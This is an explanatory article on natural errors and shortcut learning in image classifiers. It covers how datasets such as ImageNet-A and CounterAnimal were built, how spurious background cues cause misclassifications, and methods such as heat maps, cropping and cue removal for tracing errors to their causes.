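# Training on naturally occurring model errors to reduce shortcut learning in image classifiers

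## What are natural errors and shortcuts?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "shovel". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They label most photographs in standard tests correctly but mislabel some ordinary photographs that people recognize easily. A natural error is an unmodified real image that a classifier labels wrongly. Much of the literature instead uses the term "natural adversarial example", from the title of *Natural Adversarial Examples* by Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019).

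Many of these errors follow a pattern. After viewing tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that classifiers heavily associated snow with shovels, wood with nails, and feeders with hummingbirds. People often photograph shovels in snow, so a network can label many shovels correctly by responding to the snow. This rule is a shortcut, and a network that relies on it may mislabel a shovel on a lawn or predict a shovel in a snowy field that has none. Because errors can expose shortcuts, researchers have tried training classifiers on misclassified photographs or on generated images that resemble them.

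### Why training favours any predictive feature

Image classifiers are trained on a large set of labelled photographs, usually ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes. The network starts with random parameters, takes in a batch of images and outputs a probability for every class for each image. A loss function turns each output into a penalty. The most common loss function, cross-entropy, uses the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label, so the penalty is close to zero when that probability is near one and very large when it is near zero. An optimiser calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the average penalty, changes the parameters in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch.

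Training a classifier for accuracy does not specify what makes something a shovel. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) point out in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that optimising for accuracy alone leads networks to rely on any pattern that predicts the class in the training data, relevant or not. These patterns can be invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG compression settings and trained networks on recompressed images, varying how reliably the setting predicted the class. When the link was strong, the networks became worse at recognising ordinary test images but better at recognising test images compressed by the same scheme, which means that they were relying partly on compression traces to identify the class.

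### Shortcuts, spurious cues and core features

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), is the standard account of the problem. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In its toy example, a small network has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between position and class. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, so the rule a network learns depends on its architecture as well as its training data.

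An ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. Researchers usually split their images at random into a training set and a test set, so the same accidental patterns appear in both. All three rules therefore score well on the test. Their accuracy differs under a distribution shift, which is a systematic difference between the training images and the images the classifier receives later.

Two more terms describe what is in the picture rather than the rule the network applies to it. A core feature is a part or property of the object that makes the label right, such as the blade and handle of a shovel. A spurious cue is a feature that occurs with a class in the training data but doesn't define it, such as the snow. Moayeri and colleagues define the distinction statistically, so that once the core features are known, the spurious ones give no further information about the label.

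Using the background is not always a mistake, because it is real evidence when the core features are hard to read, and it stays useful for as long as the correlation holds. Current classifiers rely mostly on the object, but the background changes the outcome in a sizeable minority of cases. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. Across 35 models, accuracy was about 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the worst-matched backgrounds than on the best-matched ones. On plain backgrounds, it was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. Given only the background, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for blind guessing among 1,000 classes.

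A conflict image is one whose spurious cue points to a different class from its true label, such as a cow on a beach when the training cows stood on grass. Testing on conflict images measures a shortcut directly. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, drew handwritten digits in artificial textures and varied how often the texture matched the digit. They fitted simple classifiers on top of ten fixed image representations. When the texture always matched in training, the classifiers averaged 98.7% on new matching images and 0.5% on conflict images. When it matched only at chance level, they averaged 61.7% and 58.9%. Textured digits are very different from photographs, but the experiment shows that a classifier can score high on matching images while relying on a shortcut.

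### A worked example

Suppose a training set has 1,000 images, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds. In 950 of them the background matches the label (waterbirds over water, landbirds over land), and in the other 50 it conflicts. A classifier that uses only the background gets the 950 matching images right and the 50 conflicting images wrong, so its accuracy is 95% overall but 0% on the conflicting images. Someone who collected its errors would have every image where the background is misleading, even without knowing beforehand that the classifier relied on the background.

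Suppose a second classifier uses only the bird's shape and is right on 90% of images, whatever the background. It is far better on the conflict images but worse on average. Cross-entropy also favours the background rule, which has an average loss of about 0.20 if both classifiers are calibrated, compared with about 0.33 for the shape rule. Combining the two features lowers the loss further but corrects none of the conflict images. The background favours its class by 19 to 1 and the shape by only 9 to 1, so the best combination still follows the background wherever they disagree. It would follow the shape instead if shape were right on 99% of images. How easily a network can read the core feature therefore matters as much as how reliable the background cue is.

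*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes how a network first uses the cue to fit the majority of images. The loss on those images then flattens out, leaving little signal to push the network towards core features. After that, the network overfits to the remaining minority, in effect memorising those images one by one. In the example, the 50 training errors could vanish while the classifier still got new conflict images wrong. The errors worth collecting are therefore those on images the classifier did not train on.

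Average accuracy hides these failures when conflict images are rare. Researchers therefore divide the data into groups, one for each combination of class and cue. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) divides the bird task into four groups, based on two kinds of bird and two backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy, as defined in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), is the accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy. The background rule's worst-group accuracy is 0%. Worst-group accuracy also indicates how a classifier would perform if the mix of images shifted towards its hardest group. On a test set split evenly between matching and conflict images, the background rule's average accuracy would drop from 95% to 50%.

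The example resembles a real benchmark called Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water scenes, in which 95% of the training images have a matching background. Li and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on it from scratch and measured an accuracy of 88.8% on data like the training set and 32.2% on the worst group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with few blond men, where the task is to recognise blond hair, the corresponding accuracies were 92.4% and 50.5%. The gap does not always come from the training images. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) reports a worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 37.8% for ordinary training and 86.7% for a method that uses group labels and optimises for the worst group.

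### Three kinds of misclassified image

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) separates several meanings of "adversarial" with three definitions. Here f(x) is the label the classifier gives to image x, and O(x) is the label a perfect human judge would give.

- An unconstrained adversarial sample is any allowable input x, real or artificial, for which f(x) ≠ O(x).
- A constrained adversarial sample is a natural image x plus a perturbation δ, a change to the pixel values whose size is at most a small bound ε, for which f(x + δ) ≠ O(x + δ). People usually cannot see the change.
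- A natural adversarial sample is a natural image x, with nothing added, for which f(x) ≠ O(x). This is the natural error defined above.

A perturbation of size zero is within the bound, so every natural error is also a constrained sample. Every constrained sample is also an unconstrained one.

In theory, then, a complete defence against small perturbations would also remove natural errors, but actual defences are much narrower. The best-known, adversarial training, finds a small perturbation of a training photograph that raises the loss, and trains the network to give the perturbed picture the original label. This makes the network's output more stable for images very close to the training photographs. Collins and colleagues give the example of a classifier that uses the ocean as a cue for "shark" and may therefore misclassify a shark lying on sand. Such a photograph differs from every picture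 of a shark at sea by far more than ε, and it contains no perturbation for a defence to detect or resist. The wrong label can also be stable, with every image within ε of the photograph getting the same wrong label.

The measurements mostly agree with this reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and an adversarially trained model on ImageNet-A, their collection of natural errors. The standard model's accuracy was 2.17% and the adversarially trained model's was 1.68%. Both figures are close to zero because they selected images that had fooled ResNet-50s, so the result is better evidence that adversarial training did not help than that it did harm. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), a wider comparison, also found that robustness to small-perturbation attacks does not imply robustness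 to natural shifts.

Adversarial training can increase reliance on a cue. Moayeri and colleagues tested twenty adversarially trained networks on Waterbirds. Ten were trained on perturbations limited by the ℓ2 norm, which measures the total change across the image, and all ten lost more accuracy on conflict images than a standard network did. The other ten were trained on perturbations limited by the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value, and six of them lost more accuracy than the standard network. Moayeri and colleagues argue that when a classifier uses the background as well as the object, an attacker must spread a limited total change over both, so training encourages the classifier to use the background. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found exceptions in a mathematical model, where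 ℓ∞ perturbations reduce reliance on the cue if its correlation with the label is only moderate, or if the correlation is strong but the core feature is easy to separate. Their experiments used synthetic data, so it is uncertain how often photographs meet those conditions.

### Generating images and updating a classifier

Natural errors are scarce for some classes, so many researchers generate substitutes with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise that has been added to real images in steps. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until an image appears. Guidance is an added term that steers these steps towards a chosen property. In one version, a separate classifier scores the unfinished image, and each step moves the image towards a higher score for the wanted class. In another, the diffusion model makes one prediction with a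 text prompt and one without, and the sampler amplifies the difference between them. Researchers can also take the steering signal from the classifier under study and aim it at a wrong label. If people assign the finished image to the intended class but the classifier does not, the image is a generated error. Such an image may not resemble the errors that occur on real photographs, and training on it may not improve the classifier.

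Extra images can be used for retraining or fine-tuning. Retraining starts from fresh parameters on the altered training set. For example, Just Train Twice, a method that Li and colleagues use as a comparison, trains one network briefly, picks out the images with high loss, and trains a second network on a set in which those images appear more often. Fine-tuning continues training the finished network from its current parameters, sometimes changing only the last layer, and takes much less computation. Moayeri and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary training teaches networks the core features even when their decisions favour the cue, so brief fine-tuning on images without the cue can be enough to make them rely more on the core features. Later training can also undo the gain. Park and colleagues trained networks on small photographs overlaid with textures that matched the class only at chance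 level, and these networks scored 30.5% on conflict images. After one pass of fine-tuning on images where the texture indicated the class, the score fell to 4.7%.

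## Which photographs do classifiers get wrong, and do different classifiers fail on the same ones?

The standard ImageNet test set is too small to supply many natural errors. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that some classes would have had no images left after their first filter if they had searched only that set. They instead used photo-sharing websites to assemble ImageNet-A, 7,500 photographs on which many ordinary classifiers of the time scored close to zero.

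### Building ImageNet-A

They first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that any confusion among them would be a serious mistake. Labelling a Persian cat a candle reveals much more about a classifier than mixing up Norwich and Norfolk terriers. They left out rare classes, vague ones such as "spiral", frequent backdrops such as "valley", and overlapping classes such as "pencil case" and "pencil sharpener".

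For each class, the researchers downloaded photographs from iNaturalist (a site where people post and identify wildlife), Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, relying on users' labels and tags. Two ResNet-50 networks then classified ten crops of every photograph. The researchers kept a photograph only if both networks mislabelled all ten crops and neither gave the true class a probability above 15%.

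Some confusions, such as between Persian cats and lynxes, were far more common than others, so the researchers kept at most 15 examples of each confusion. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the class list spent several months picking out clear photographs that showed only one of the classes.

For dragonflies, the team downloaded 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925 of them, or 11%, and the cap on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452. The students selected 80, about one in a thousand of the downloads. With more time, they could have selected hundreds more.

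People can still recognise what is in ImageNet-A's photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated their students' accuracy at about 90%, and ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. But ImageNet-A's photographs differ greatly from ImageNet's own. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two collections of images differ in the statistics of a network's features, is about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets and about 50 between either set and ImageNet-A.

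### What goes wrong in the photographs

Many of the errors involve objects that often appear in photographs of a particular class. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers associated snow with shovels, leafy branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys, and dumpsters with garbage trucks.

In other cases the classifier applies a class too broadly, to anything with a similar shape or material. It may label bare metal a sundial, or thin radiating lines a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders). Networks also labelled bicycles and circles "tricycle", and keyboards and calculators "digital clock". Some dragonfly errors suggested that the networks relied too much on colour and texture. In one test, a network confidently labelled a photograph "banana", and changing the colours was enough to correct the label.

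Some errors fit none of these descriptions. Across pictures of a swimming alligator, the predicted class switched between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. If the classifier had simply linked water to one class, its predictions would have been more consistent.

The researchers identified these patterns by eye and illustrated some with heatmaps of the image regions that influenced a prediction. They did not count how many errors belong to each pattern, so the share that comes from backgrounds is unknown. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) found that larger input images narrowed the gap between two kinds of network, which suggests that small objects may also contribute to the errors.

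### Do the errors transfer?

Most other classifiers of the period also failed on the photographs that the two filtering networks got wrong. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that was not used in the filtering, had an accuracy of 2.16%. The older networks AlexNet and VGG-16 scored 1.77% and 2.63%, and a ResNet-50 that the researchers retrained from scratch scored 2.17%. Random guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5%.

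Scores on the filtered photographs show that different classifiers' errors overlap heavily. If the errors were unrelated, filtering with one classifier would not change another's accuracy. A network that was right on 85% of the downloaded photographs would still be right on about 85% of those that remained.

Hendrycks and colleagues had reason to doubt that different classifiers would fail on the same photographs. Earlier work had found that most small pixel perturbations made to fool one network transfer only within its own family of architectures. In language processing, BERT's errors did not reliably carry over even to GPT-1, a weaker model.

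Vision transformers did better. These networks divide an image into patches and compare them with one another, instead of sliding small filters over the image. The transformer DeiT-base scored 28.2%, so it still misclassified almost three quarters of the photographs. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) also found that transformers are susceptible to the same images. It cautions that the photographs may be harder for ResNets because they were chosen using a ResNet-50's errors, which would make any other architecture look better than it is.

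The networks' failures probably overlap partly because they all learned the same cues from ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to reduce the overlap by first training a ResNet-50 on Places365, a large collection of labelled scenes that other researchers had found to produce different internal features. After further training on ImageNet, the network scored only 1.56%.

Shared errors alone do not show that classifiers rely on the same cues, because every network could misclassify a tiny or half-hidden object without using a shortcut. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) provides more direct evidence. For each class, it measures the gap in accuracy between images with the class's usual spurious cues and images without them. The average correlation of these gaps between pairs of diverse models was 0.69, so models tend to depend on spurious cues in the same classes.

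### The limits of selecting against one model

The two ResNet-50s used to filter ImageNet-A score close to zero on it by construction. Only other networks' scores are informative, and even those depend on how similar the network is to the ResNet-50s.

The set also can't be used to estimate how often classifiers fail. The researchers removed the easy and moderately difficult images, so a score of 2% on ImageNet-A does not mean that a classifier gets 98% of ordinary photographs wrong. The dragonfly counts are only a rough guide. The filter kept 11% of the downloaded photographs, but it may have kept some of them because a user had given the wrong label. On the other hand, it removed photographs that a network recognised in only one of ten crops, and a classifier that sees a single crop might well get those wrong.

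ImageNet-A also does not show which confusions are most common. The cap of 15 images per pair of classes evens out differences in frequency by design, and the students then selected images by hand. A shortcut that causes thousands of errors could therefore supply no more images for one pair of classes than a shortcut that causes a few dozen.

### Early attempts at a remedy

Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether known ways of making classifiers more robust would help. The table gives results from the 2021 conference version of their work.

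| Network or change in training | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 1.68% |
| ResNet-50, Stylized ImageNet | 2.30% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 3.8% |
| ResNet-50, Mixup | 6.6% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 7.3% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.59% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
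| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

Stylized ImageNet repaints the training photographs in the styles of artworks, which makes texture a poor guide to the class. Training on it raised accuracy by only 0.13 points. The gain should have been much larger if reliance on texture were the main cause of the errors and this training removed it. Methods that blend training images did somewhat better. AugMix mixes several altered versions of one photograph, Mixup averages two photographs and their labels, and CutMix pastes a region of one photograph into another.

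Starting from ImageNet-21K added 9.24 points to a ResNet-50, but that dataset has about 14 million images in 21,000 classes, more than ten times as many images as the standard version. Changes to the network's design helped more. Res2Net-50, which replaces the building blocks of a ResNet-50, scored higher than the ResNet-50 with the extra data. The result for DeiT is harder to interpret because its training included Mixup, which by itself had added about 4 points to a ResNet-50.

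Hendrycks and colleagues also tried training on the errors. They fine-tuned the ordinary ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, an average of 30 photographs per class, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy stayed below 2%, and the right class was among the network's five most likely answers less than 5% of the time. They tried this with one network and few images per class, so a larger collection or another training method might still work.

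### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The best image models now get most of ImageNet-A right. *DINOv3* (2025) compares large encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numerical features. The researchers froze each encoder and trained only a linear classifier on its features, using the ordinary ImageNet training set. Accuracy on ImageNet-A was 89.0% with the encoder PE-core, 86.9% with DINOv3 and 84.6% with SigLIP 2. The PE-core result is about the same as the estimated accuracy of the graduate students.

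The linear classifiers were trained on the same labelled photographs as the networks that scored 2%, so the gain comes mostly from the encoders' features. PE-core and SigLIP 2 learned their features from images paired with text, and DINOv3 from images alone. The encoders also received larger images, 448 or 512 pixels a side compared with the usual 224 for earlier networks, which should help with small objects.

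Encoders that score similarly on ImageNet's validation images can still score very differently on ImageNet-A. Franca, another encoder trained without labels, scored 84.8% on the validation images, 3.6 points behind DINOv3. On ImageNet-A it scored 56.5%, 30.4 points behind.

*IronViT* (2026) includes ImageNet-A in a comparison of models that were not trained on ImageNet labels. PE-core and SigLIP 2 had the highest average accuracy across ImageNet and four harder or altered versions of it.

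These encoders may have been trained on photographs like those in ImageNet-A, since their training sets contain hundreds of millions of images or more. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tests this possibility for CLIP, an earlier model that learned to match web images with their captions, by removing training images that were unusually similar to the test images and retraining the model. The largest relative drops in accuracy were 11.08% on sketches and 5.99% on artistic renditions, so the drop on ImageNet-A was less than 5.99%. Near-copies therefore explain little of CLIP's advantage on ImageNet-A, although the experiment used a small version of CLIP and did not cover the encoders of 2025.

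### Errors collected against CLIP

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the photographs in ImageNet-A to fool networks trained on ImageNet. A model trained on web-scale collections of captioned images may have learned different shortcuts, so a high score on ImageNet-A does not show that it doesn't rely on backgrounds. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a dataset built to look for such shortcuts.

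They collected 300 to 800 recent iNaturalist photographs for each of many animal classes. They discarded unclear photographs, including any in which the animal did not fill most of the frame, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They then classified the photographs with one CLIP model, a small vision transformer (ViT-B/32) trained on the LAION-400M collection of captioned images. CLIP can classify an image without further training by comparing it with a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a flamingo".

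The researchers kept a class if the model's accuracy on it varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each class, they called the photographs with the highest-accuracy background "easy" and those with the lowest-accuracy background "hard". The finished set has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. For polar bears, the model's accuracy was 97.62% on snow and 70.91% on grass. For vultures, it was 87.76% against the sky and 41.84% in trees.

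Selecting whole backgrounds has an advantage over selecting individual errors, because both groups contain photographs the model got right and ones it got wrong. The selection still accounts for part of the drop, so the results for other models are more informative.

| Network | Training images | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to select) | LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
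| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.11% | 52.17% | 20.94 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.00 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.23% | 66.27% | 15.96 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.61 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.44% | 66.07% | 15.37 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97% | 74.98% | 9.99 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |

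Every CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tested lost accuracy on the hard group. Moving from 400 million to 2 billion training images made little difference for ViT-B/16. The drop was smaller for larger networks and for networks trained on carefully filtered images. ViT-L/14 lost 9.39 points when trained on the filtered DataComp collection, compared with 15.96 when trained on LAION-2B.

Among models with the same ViT-B/16 design, the one trained on ImageNet had a smaller accuracy drop than any of the CLIP versions. Wang and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust to the cues in CounterAnimal. On ImageNet-A, the ranking is reversed and CLIP models do better. In each case, the researchers had chosen photographs to be hard for the kind of model that did worse, so neither ranking shows which kind relies less on shortcuts in general.

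A later paper, *From What to How* (2025), tests how well models distinguish true members of a class from distractor images that contain only an associated cue. CLIP was more robust to these distractors than linear classifiers, and larger versions did better. The distractors covered 50 cues already known from ImageNet and others that the researchers found in CLIP itself. CLIP did much worse when a class name was ambiguous, such as "crane", or when an image contained written words.

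Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect shortcuts in CLIP. In their simplified linear model, each image has a core feature with average strength 1 and variance σ², and a less noisy spurious cue with average strength μ that agrees with the label with probability p. They prove that if p is close to 1 and μ is at least (σ² + 2)/2, the error rate on conflict images is at least about 1 − Φ(κ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and κ is a fraction with numerator σ² + 2 − 2μp and a positive denominator. With σ² = 1 and p almost 1, a cue of strength 1.5 makes κ about zero, so the model gets at least about half of the conflict images wrong. A stronger cue makes κ negative, which raises this lower bound above half.

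An experiment with real CLIP models supported this result. The researchers fine-tuned them on images of nine kinds of object, each paired with a background colour 80% of the time. Training with CLIP's caption-matching objective gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary training with labels, even when the captions named the background colour.

Backgrounds may not account for all of the drop on CounterAnimal, because animals in unusual places may also be harder to see. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model to cut out the animals and place them on plain grey. This shrank the gap between the easy and hard groups from 15.0 to 8.5 points for a CLIP ViT-L/14. The same treatment raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 83.6% to 96.0%, so it can remove most of the errors where backgrounds are the main problem.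 Rubinstein and colleagues infer that the hard photographs in CounterAnimal may be roughly 8 to 10 points harder for reasons other than their backgrounds.

This estimate is rough. The researchers took the animal to be the cut-out for which CLIP gave the true label the highest probability, but a classifier in use would not have the true label. Choosing without the label left a similar gap of 8.8 points, while less accurate cut-outs from another segmentation method left 12.7. The remaining gap is also close to the 7.65 to 9.99 points that the stronger ImageNet networks lost on the full photographs. Some of the loss in these networks and in the best CLIP models may therefore come from poses, lighting or partly hidden animals instead of the background.

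## How can an error be traced to the feature that caused it?

A misclassified photograph does not show why the classifier failed. If a network does not recognise a shark lying on sand, the cause may be the sand, the shark's pose, its small size in the frame or an incorrect label. Attributing the error to the sand means claiming that the network would have been right if the shark had been in water and nothing else had changed.

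The strongest evidence that a feature caused an error comes from adding or removing that feature while keeping the object the same. Cropping and zooming give weaker evidence because they change several things at once. Heat maps give the weakest evidence because they leave the photograph unchanged. Researchers can also group many errors by what the images have in common to help them decide which feature to test.

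### What heat maps show

A gradient heat map shows how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the probability of a chosen class. Collins and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to compute heat maps for three ImageNet-A photographs, each for the wrong class the network had predicted. For a school bus the network labelled "snowplow", the gradient was strongest on the bus and the snowbanks beside the road. For a snail labelled "cockroach", it was strongest on the snail and its shadow, and for a switch labelled "pay phone", on the switch. They suggest that the network associates vehicles beside snowbanks with snowplows, dark elliptical objects with cockroaches, and upright rectangular boxes with pay phones.

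Only the snowplow explanation involves a background. In the other two photographs, the gradient is mostly on the object, which suggests an overly broad class. The snowplow map highlights both the bus and the snow, so it does not show whether the network would have recognised the same bus on a bare road.

A gradient measures how the score responds to very small changes in the image, whereas a claim that a feature caused an error is about a large change, such as removing the feature. Suppose a network's snowplow score rises with the amount of snow until snow covers a tenth of the picture, and then levels off. In a picture that is half snow, changing one snow pixel has no effect on the score, so a heat map of the gradients is blank over the snow, yet removing all the snow would lower the score. A pixel can also have a steep gradient even if replacing the whole region around it would leave the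 label unchanged.

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) applied Grad-CAM, a coarser kind of heat map, to 100 random ImageNet-A photographs. In about 70% of the misclassified ones, the highlighted area did not overlap the object. In one, the surroundings of a stingray contributed to the label "volcano". In another, a network labelled a garter snake "stone wall", and the map highlighted the stone ground beside it. The second error may not involve a shortcut, since the network could have named the stone instead of the snake.

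Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested heat maps on networks whose shortcuts they knew. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to X-rays and dog photographs as a cue for one class, then compared networks that relied on the cue with networks that did not. Heat maps could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers already suspected them and used images that contained them, but were less effective for the blur. On images without the cue, the maps did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of network, and they sometimes pointed to a cue that the network did not use.

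The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. None of the explanation methods helped participants detect the shortcut unless they had been warned about possible cues. Even then, only a method that tests a concept named in advance helped, and only when the cue was visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanation methods and argues that some may be able to detect unknown cues.

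### Changing the framing

Li and colleagues noticed that ImageNet-A photographs often have small objects, cluttered scenes and unusual backgrounds. To reduce the influence of the background, they used Faster R-CNN, an object detector that proposes regions of an image and classifies each one. They used the class of its most confident detection as the label for the whole photograph. Separately, ten volunteers drew boxes around the objects, and the researchers gave ordinary classifiers only the contents of the boxes.

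| Network | Full photograph | With detector | Cropped by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 10.23% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt101-32x4d | 5.85% | 22.31% | 34.80% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 45.74% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73% | 53.95% | 59.63% |

AdvProp adds adversarially perturbed images to the training data. The ResNet-50's accuracy starts at zero by construction, so the gains for the other networks are better evidence. The larger images given to the detectors explain little of their advantage. Fine-tuning and testing the ResNeXt on full photographs at the larger size raised its accuracy only to 7.43%, about 15 percentage points below the detector's.

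Cropping removes background and enlarges the object, because the classifier stretches every crop to its usual input size. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues sorted the crops by size and gave each group to the ResNet-50 at a resolution that kept the objects close to their original size, which resulted in an accuracy of 16.94%. They therefore attribute roughly 17 points of the gain mainly to less background and the other 8 mainly to larger objects. Enlargement helped small objects most. Among 868 crops about an eighth of the standard input size, doubling the resolution raised accuracy from 7.60% to 27.53%.

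The 17 points do not isolate the effect of learned background cues, because cropping removes both the unusual setting and other objects that the network might have named instead. The figure could also be too low, because a ResNet-50 is not trained on tiny images and some backgrounds help it. The network still misclassified about three quarters of the crops, so framing does not explain most of its errors. People can recognise most of the objects in similar images. Li and colleagues used the crops that the ResNet-50 still got wrong to build a set in which objects fill about as much of the frame as in ImageNet. Two trained annotators correctly labelled 79.5% and 76.7% of a sample of 600 images from this set.

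Zooming gives a similar result without anyone marking the object. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) resized each photograph to 36 scales and cropped it at nine positions, making 324 versions. Simply enlarging ImageNet-A photographs and cropping to the centre raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%, partly because the objects tend to be near the centre.

At least one of the 324 versions produced the right label for 66.68% of ImageNet-A. This is little evidence of what caused the errors, because 324 independent random guesses among 200 classes would include the right one about 80% of the time. With the 36 most useful versions, the ResNet-50 reached 55.68%, compared with 18% for the researchers' random baseline. This is clearly better than guessing, but the researchers chose those versions after seeing which ones worked. A classifier in use would also need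 a way to choose among the versions.

The cropping and zooming results show that clutter and object size contribute to many ImageNet-A errors, but they cannot show that a classifier has learned to associate a particular background with a particular class.

### Adding or removing the suspected cue

A more direct test changes the cue but keeps the object the same. Suppose a classifier mislabels a photograph of a shark on sand, and an editor replaces the sand with water without altering the shark. If the prediction changes from wrong to right, the sand was necessary for the error in that photograph. Adding sand to a correctly classified photograph tests whether the cue is enough to cause an error.

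The effect of replacing an image's background depends on the type of model as well as the picture. In a test reported in *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021), researchers kept the most confidently detected object in each image and replaced everything around it. The object detector's class probabilities changed little. Unlike ordinary classifiers, detectors learn from labels that give each object's position and size, so this result does not rule out background shortcuts in classifiers.

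#### Photographs that contain only the cue

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for real photographs that show a cue without the object. They call a spurious feature "harmful" if it is enough on its own to make the classifier predict the class. To find candidates, they analysed the last set of features a network computes before its class scores. Multiplying each feature by its weight for a class gives its contribution to that class's score. Principal component analysis then finds the main ways in which these contributions vary among the class's training images. The score can be written as

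score of class k = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …,

where each α is the contribution of one component for image x. In the hummingbird class, one component corresponded to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the training images.

For each selected component, the researchers started from a grey image and altered it to increase α. If a feeder appeared but no bird did, the component was a candidate spurious feature. They used an adversarially trained network for this step because an ordinary one would have produced meaningless noise. One researcher inspected ten components for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which took about 13 hours, and a second checked the selections. The two agreed on 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

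The researchers then searched a collection of 9 million photographs, and in some cases Flickr, for images with the cue but not the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled feeders without birds "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus plants "koala". Some of the feeders had bees on them, and "bee" is an ImageNet class, so in those photographs the cue led the classifiers to the wrong label even though a correct one was available. The classifiers also labelled many fountains "fireboat" because images in both classes often include jets of water.

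These photographs are unedited, so masks and editing traces cannot explain the predictions. A mask over the object can leave its outline visible, and a box over it can hide much of the scene. But two real photographs differ in many ways, and a photograph of an empty feeder does not show what caused an error in a particular photograph of a bee. The researchers also selected photographs that strongly activated the component and that classifiers got wrong, so the examples show that the error occurs but not how often.

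Spurious ImageNet, a dataset built for a broader comparison, contains 75 photographs for each of 100 features, all showing the cue without the class object. The score measures how well a classifier's probability for a class separates these photographs from real examples of the class, with 1 meaning perfect separation and 0.5 meaning chance. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, scored 0.803 when trained on standard ImageNet and 0.910 when first trained on the larger ImageNet-21K. Some cues, such as feeders and flags, are classes of their own in ImageNet-21K.

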